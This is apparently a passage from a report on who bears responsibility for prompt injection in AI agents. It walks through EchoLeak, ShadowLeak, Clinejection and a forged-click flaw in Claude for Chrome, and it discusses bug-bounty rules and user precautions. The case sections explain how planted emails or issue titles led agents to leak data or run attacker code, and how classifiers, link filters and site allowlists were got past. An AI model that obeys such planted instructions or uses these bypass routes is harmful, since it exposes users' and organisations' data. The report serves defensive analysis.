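OWASP's August 2026 list put prompt injection first despite the small number of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' concern about the second-ranked risk, disclosure of sensitive information, closely matched the recorded incidents. The mismatch between concern and incidents therefore does not extend to every risk on the list, and practitioners may be overestimating prompt injection.

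Rehberger has a less comforting explanation for the calm: the "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for how organisations get used to breaking their own safety rules when nothing goes wrong. Willison notes that it is partly blamed for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, whose investigators found this kind of failure at NASA. Discussing Rehberger's essay in December 2025, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm.

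The comparison with Challenger cannot settle how dangerous prompt injection is, because a long period without a disaster would also be expected if the risk were small. It does fit companies that know about a working attack and give their agents more access anyway. The history of SQL injection also suggests that a low number of attacks in the early years is weak evidence of safety. David C dates the first descriptions of that attack to the 1990s, but it peaked only after databases had become central to many websites, few of which had defences. He fears "a similar wave of breaches" as developers add language models to most applications. Agents with broad access to their users' accounts have had much less time to attract attackers. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, two months after Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome.

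## Who was made responsible in practice

A company that receives a report of a working attack has to decide whether the report describes a flaw, who should repair it and whether to pay the person who found it. These decisions take somebody's time or money, so they are a better guide to responsibility than a statement that the problem is unsolved. In the two best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the company that built the product made the repair by changing the software around the model.

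### EchoLeak and the software around Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker first sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and send confidential data out through the web address of an image, a route OWASP had described in 2023. "Zero-click" means the employee did not have to click on anything, although she did have to use Copilot.

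Microsoft already had defences against each stage. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of permitted sites limited where images could come from. Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like a message to a colleague and never mentioned AI. The filter missed links written in one valid format. The permitted list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. A similar weakness made OpenAI distrust simple lists of trusted sites when it designed Safe Url.

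In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft's blocks had failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many ways in. That may explain why the classifier failed, but the gaps in the link filter and the permitted list were ordinary software flaws.

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as a security vulnerability, and it was listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes it as "Ai command injection", close to the name Cefalu reportedly used when he wrote to OpenAI in 2022. The record also places it in the general category for injection flaws, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements before passing text to another component. That category fits the link filter, which missed a piece of syntax, better than it fits the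 email, which was written in ordinary sentences and had no special elements to neutralise. Glyph had made the same point about such attacks in general.

The two official severity scores for the flaw also differ, although they use the same scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both scores reflect that an attacker needed no privileges and could expose highly confidential data. Only the higher score also reflects Microsoft's judgment that the attacker could reach beyond the security limits of the vulnerable component and tamper slightly with data.

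The fix took about five months, which Gruss called very long for such a flaw. He said the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and deployed the full fix on its own servers before Aim published in June. It told Goldman that it had updated its products, that no customers had been affected, and that customers did not need to act.

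That statement did not specify the changes. Reddy and Gujral (2025), who worked only from public information, report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also report that Microsoft added options to restrict when Copilot can base its answers on outside communications, such as emails from strangers. Both are changes to the product, and neither Reddy and Gujral nor Microsoft mentioned a change to the model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained.

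This fits the policy Microsoft described in July 2025. The company designs its systems so that a successful injection should not harm customers, and after Rehberger reported a leak through images, it blocked that route and looked for variants. Willison (2025), who had seen similar attacks on a dozen products, described EchoLeak as a variant too. Blocking a route stops leaks through that route, but somebody has to find the next one before an attacker does.

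Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, customers could not have prevented the attack through administrator settings or user behaviour. They had even less chance of noticing an attack that used ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the employer's own monitoring might record nothing, because the request came from OpenAI's servers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users in either case.

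Gruss thought a lasting fix would need either models that separate instructions from data or mandatory guardrails in the applications built on them. His company sold guardrails, so he had an interest in the second option, but Microsoft could add guardrails immediately, while it could not retrain GPT-4 on its own.

### Clinejection and a bot with too many permissions

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers install in their code editors. On 21 December 2025, it added a bot to its GitHub page to sort issues (public bug reports and requests). The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cline configured it so that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue, and so that Claude could run commands on the machine that processed the issue.

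In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found that text in the title of a GitHub issue could make Claude install and run an attacker's code. Claude did so in every test he ran on a copy of Cline's project. Anthropic had reported that 1.4 percent of attacks on the same model succeeded in its browser extension, but those attacks were different and the extension had its own safeguards. A developer who used that figure to judge the safety of a GitHub bot would have badly underestimated the risk.

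The bot had limited permissions on GitHub and could not publish anything itself. But it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant files there, wait for that process to use them, and steal its publishing credentials, which could also publish the versions that ordinary users installed. A month earlier, GitHub had changed how it clears old files from such stores, which made the attack much easier. As with Tymshare's compiler, the danger came from several decisions that seemed reasonable separately.

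Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. Nobody dealt with it until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous message claiming that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on users' machines. The altered version was available for about eight hours.

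OpenClaw is legitimate software, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack's overall impact was low. Khan could not confirm how the thief obtained the credential. He found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, and thought the bot was the most obvious way in. Clinejection is therefore a probable but unproven case of prompt injection leading to a real attack, which makes it unusual among the researchers' demonstrations.

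In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) blamed the company's own choices. He wrote that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine. This is close to the rule David C had endorsed, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

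Cline's changes follow the same reasoning. It removed the bot and said any future version would have read-only access. It stopped using shared temporary files in processes that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to its source code. It also began setting up a formal process for answering security reports. None of these changes makes Claude harder to deceive. Rizwan did not blame Anthropic, although a more resistant model might have ignored the issue title.

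He was right to accept most of the responsibility, because a bot that sorts issues doesn't need to run commands, and only Cline could remove that ability. The missed reports and the surviving credential had nothing to do with language models. The people who received unwanted software had never used the bot and probably didn't know it existed, so they could not have avoided the risk by prompting an agent carefully.

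### What earns a bounty

Companies with bug-bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws, and set rules for which flaws they accept as their own. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its scale for rating vulnerabilities. The scale lists prompt injection under "Inference Manipulation", and Microsoft rates its severity by the security impact. It assesses problems with the content of answers separately. In July 2025, Microsoft added that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability" in itself, since any text put into a model is meant to influence the output. It becomes a vulnerability when it leads to harm such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

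Microsoft's bounty rules apply the same test. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker, such as one that makes a chatbot misbehave only in the attacker's own session. Attempts to reveal a system prompt normally earn nothing either, although Willison had expected in 2022 that companies would guard these prompts as valuable property. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

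That last rule splits responsibility for an attack such as EchoLeak between two companies. Microsoft might consider it OpenAI's problem if a researcher showed only that GPT-4 obeyed a sentence in an email, but a researcher who used that sentence to get a customer's files out of Copilot had found a critical vulnerability in a Microsoft product. The rule gives researchers a reason to look for complete routes to data, which an application developer can close, and less reason to report the underlying weakness.

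OpenAI treats prompt injection as partly a safety problem and partly a security problem. In November 2025, it offered rewards for injections with a realistic path to exposing users' data. On 25 March 2026, it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. This programme covers third-party text that reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those concerning biological risks. Staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes.

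The new programme makes it easier to report an attack that works through persuasion alone, which a purely conventional security programme might reject because there is no broken code to patch. However, security vulnerabilities often get an entry in a public catalogue, as EchoLeak did, and OpenAI promised nothing similar for safety reports in its announcement. If companies handle injections as safety problems and publish no record of them, counts that rely on public databases, such as OWASP's, will understate how many working attacks researchers have found.

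The Safety Bug Bounty also requires that an attack work at least 50 percent of the time. The example OpenAI published that month, the email about a company reorganisation, worked exactly 50 percent of the time. A threshold saves staff from investigating results nobody can reproduce, but this one excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. An injection that works 5 percent of the time has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

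OpenAI may still investigate reports of attacks that fall short of the 50 percent success rate required for a reward, and it uses its own attacking models to look for weaknesses that outsiders miss. But as models improve, fewer attacks will meet that threshold, and the programme will reward fewer of the reports that OpenAI needs to find the remaining weaknesses.

Both companies' rules are also weakest where the harm is a false answer. OpenAI's explanation of prompt injection includes the example of a property listing that tricks an agent into recommending it against the user's criteria. That attack seems unlikely to qualify as a data leak, and OpenAI might not consider one bad recommendation a material harm. A company can therefore warn users about an attack as prompt injection but decline to treat it as a flaw when a researcher reports it.

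### What OpenAI asks of users

Users are responsible for some of the remaining work. OpenAI recommends four main precautions to people who use Atlas and ChatGPT's agent, and gives a reason for each.

| Precaution | OpenAI's reason | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use logged-out mode, in which the agent is not signed in to the user's accounts | An agent should have only the access its task requires | The user recognising that the task needs no login |
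| Keep the page open in Watch Mode on sensitive sites; the agent pauses if the user leaves | The user stays aware of what the agent is doing, like a driver with hands on the wheel of a self-driving car | OpenAI identifying the site as sensitive, and the user paying attention |
| Review confirmations before a purchase or an email | The user can check the action and the information it would share | The user noticing what is wrong |
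| Give narrow instructions | Hidden text can mislead an agent more easily when the user has given it wide latitude | The user knowing in advance what the task involves |

There is a reasonable case for giving users these choices, since only they know whether they intend a purchase or whether a bank statement should go to a particular accountant. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended logged-in mode only for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. He said adding ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than dealing with all of one's email. OpenAI says it wants people to understand the risks so they can make informed decisions.

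Willison praised logged-out mode as "very smart" and already used a similar arrangement with his own coding agents. He objected to logged-in mode because OpenAI was delegating security decisions to its users, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Soon after Atlas launched, he also tried Watch Mode on GitHub and on a banking site. It did not appear on either, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application. This was one informal test of a new product, and OpenAI may have improved the feature since, but a user who had read about Watch Mode could easily have assumed it was protecting them.

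Willison's objection applies to the four precautions to different degrees. Logged-out mode is the fairest because it works even if the user cannot recognize an injection. An agent that is not signed in to the user's bank cannot use the account. OpenAI could reduce the user's burden further by starting every task logged out and asking for access to one site when the task requires it. Giving narrow instructions also takes little effort, but OpenAI concedes that it only reduces the chance of an attack.

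Confirmations and Watch Mode require more of users, who have to spot the attack themselves. They work best where the user would check the result anyway. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft relies on this kind of consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an attack. A user who has to watch an agent fill in forms for half an hour gains little from delegating the task, and one who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next.

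People can also turn such protections off. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, found that another extension in the user's browser could forge a click and set off any of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read Gmail, Google Docs and the user's calendar, because the Claude extension never checked that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the agent read the data silently.

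The attack forged a click and did not need to hide an instruction in text, so strictly speaking it was not a prompt injection. It could be fixed by checking the click, but not by training Claude to distrust web pages. Anthropic made both the model and the extension, and here it was responsible as the application developer. The user's choice of mode made the consequences worse, but Anthropic had offered that mode and failed to verify the click.

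### Who owes a fix and who carries the risk

The party that should fix prompt injection is often not the one harmed if the fix fails. Microsoft and Cline made the repairs, but an attack on Copilot would have exposed Microsoft's customers' documents, and the altered version of Cline reached people who had no control over the bot. OpenAI's comparison with scams doesn't settle who should bear the loss. Banks can make fraud tolerable partly by refunding customers, whereas OpenAI's advice to users covers how to avoid an injection but not compensation for one.

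The table gives the division of responsibility that each framing implies. The last column covers the harm that remains after everyone has met those responsibilities.

| Framing | What counts as a fix | Who owes it | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding flaw like SQL injection | A reliable separation between instructions and data | The model developer, because application developers have no equivalent of a parameterised query | Until the separation exists, anyone who builds or uses an application without it |
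| A careless prompt | Clearer wording, delimiters and reminders | The application developer | The application's users |
| A vulnerability of applications | Few permissions, and approval for sensitive actions | The application developer and the deploying organisation | The deploying organisation, and customers whose data it holds |
| A gap in training | A model that ranks its sources correctly, or at least resists more attacks | The model developer | Application developers who rely on the model, and their users |
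| A fault of system design | Limits that hold when the model is deceived | Whoever grants the access, usually the application developer | People who receive false answers, and users who connect risky tools themselves |
| A lasting risk like fraud | Losses low enough to tolerate, through monitoring, limits and quick responses | The company that runs the agent, with some precautions by users | The first victims of each new attack, unless the company compensates them |
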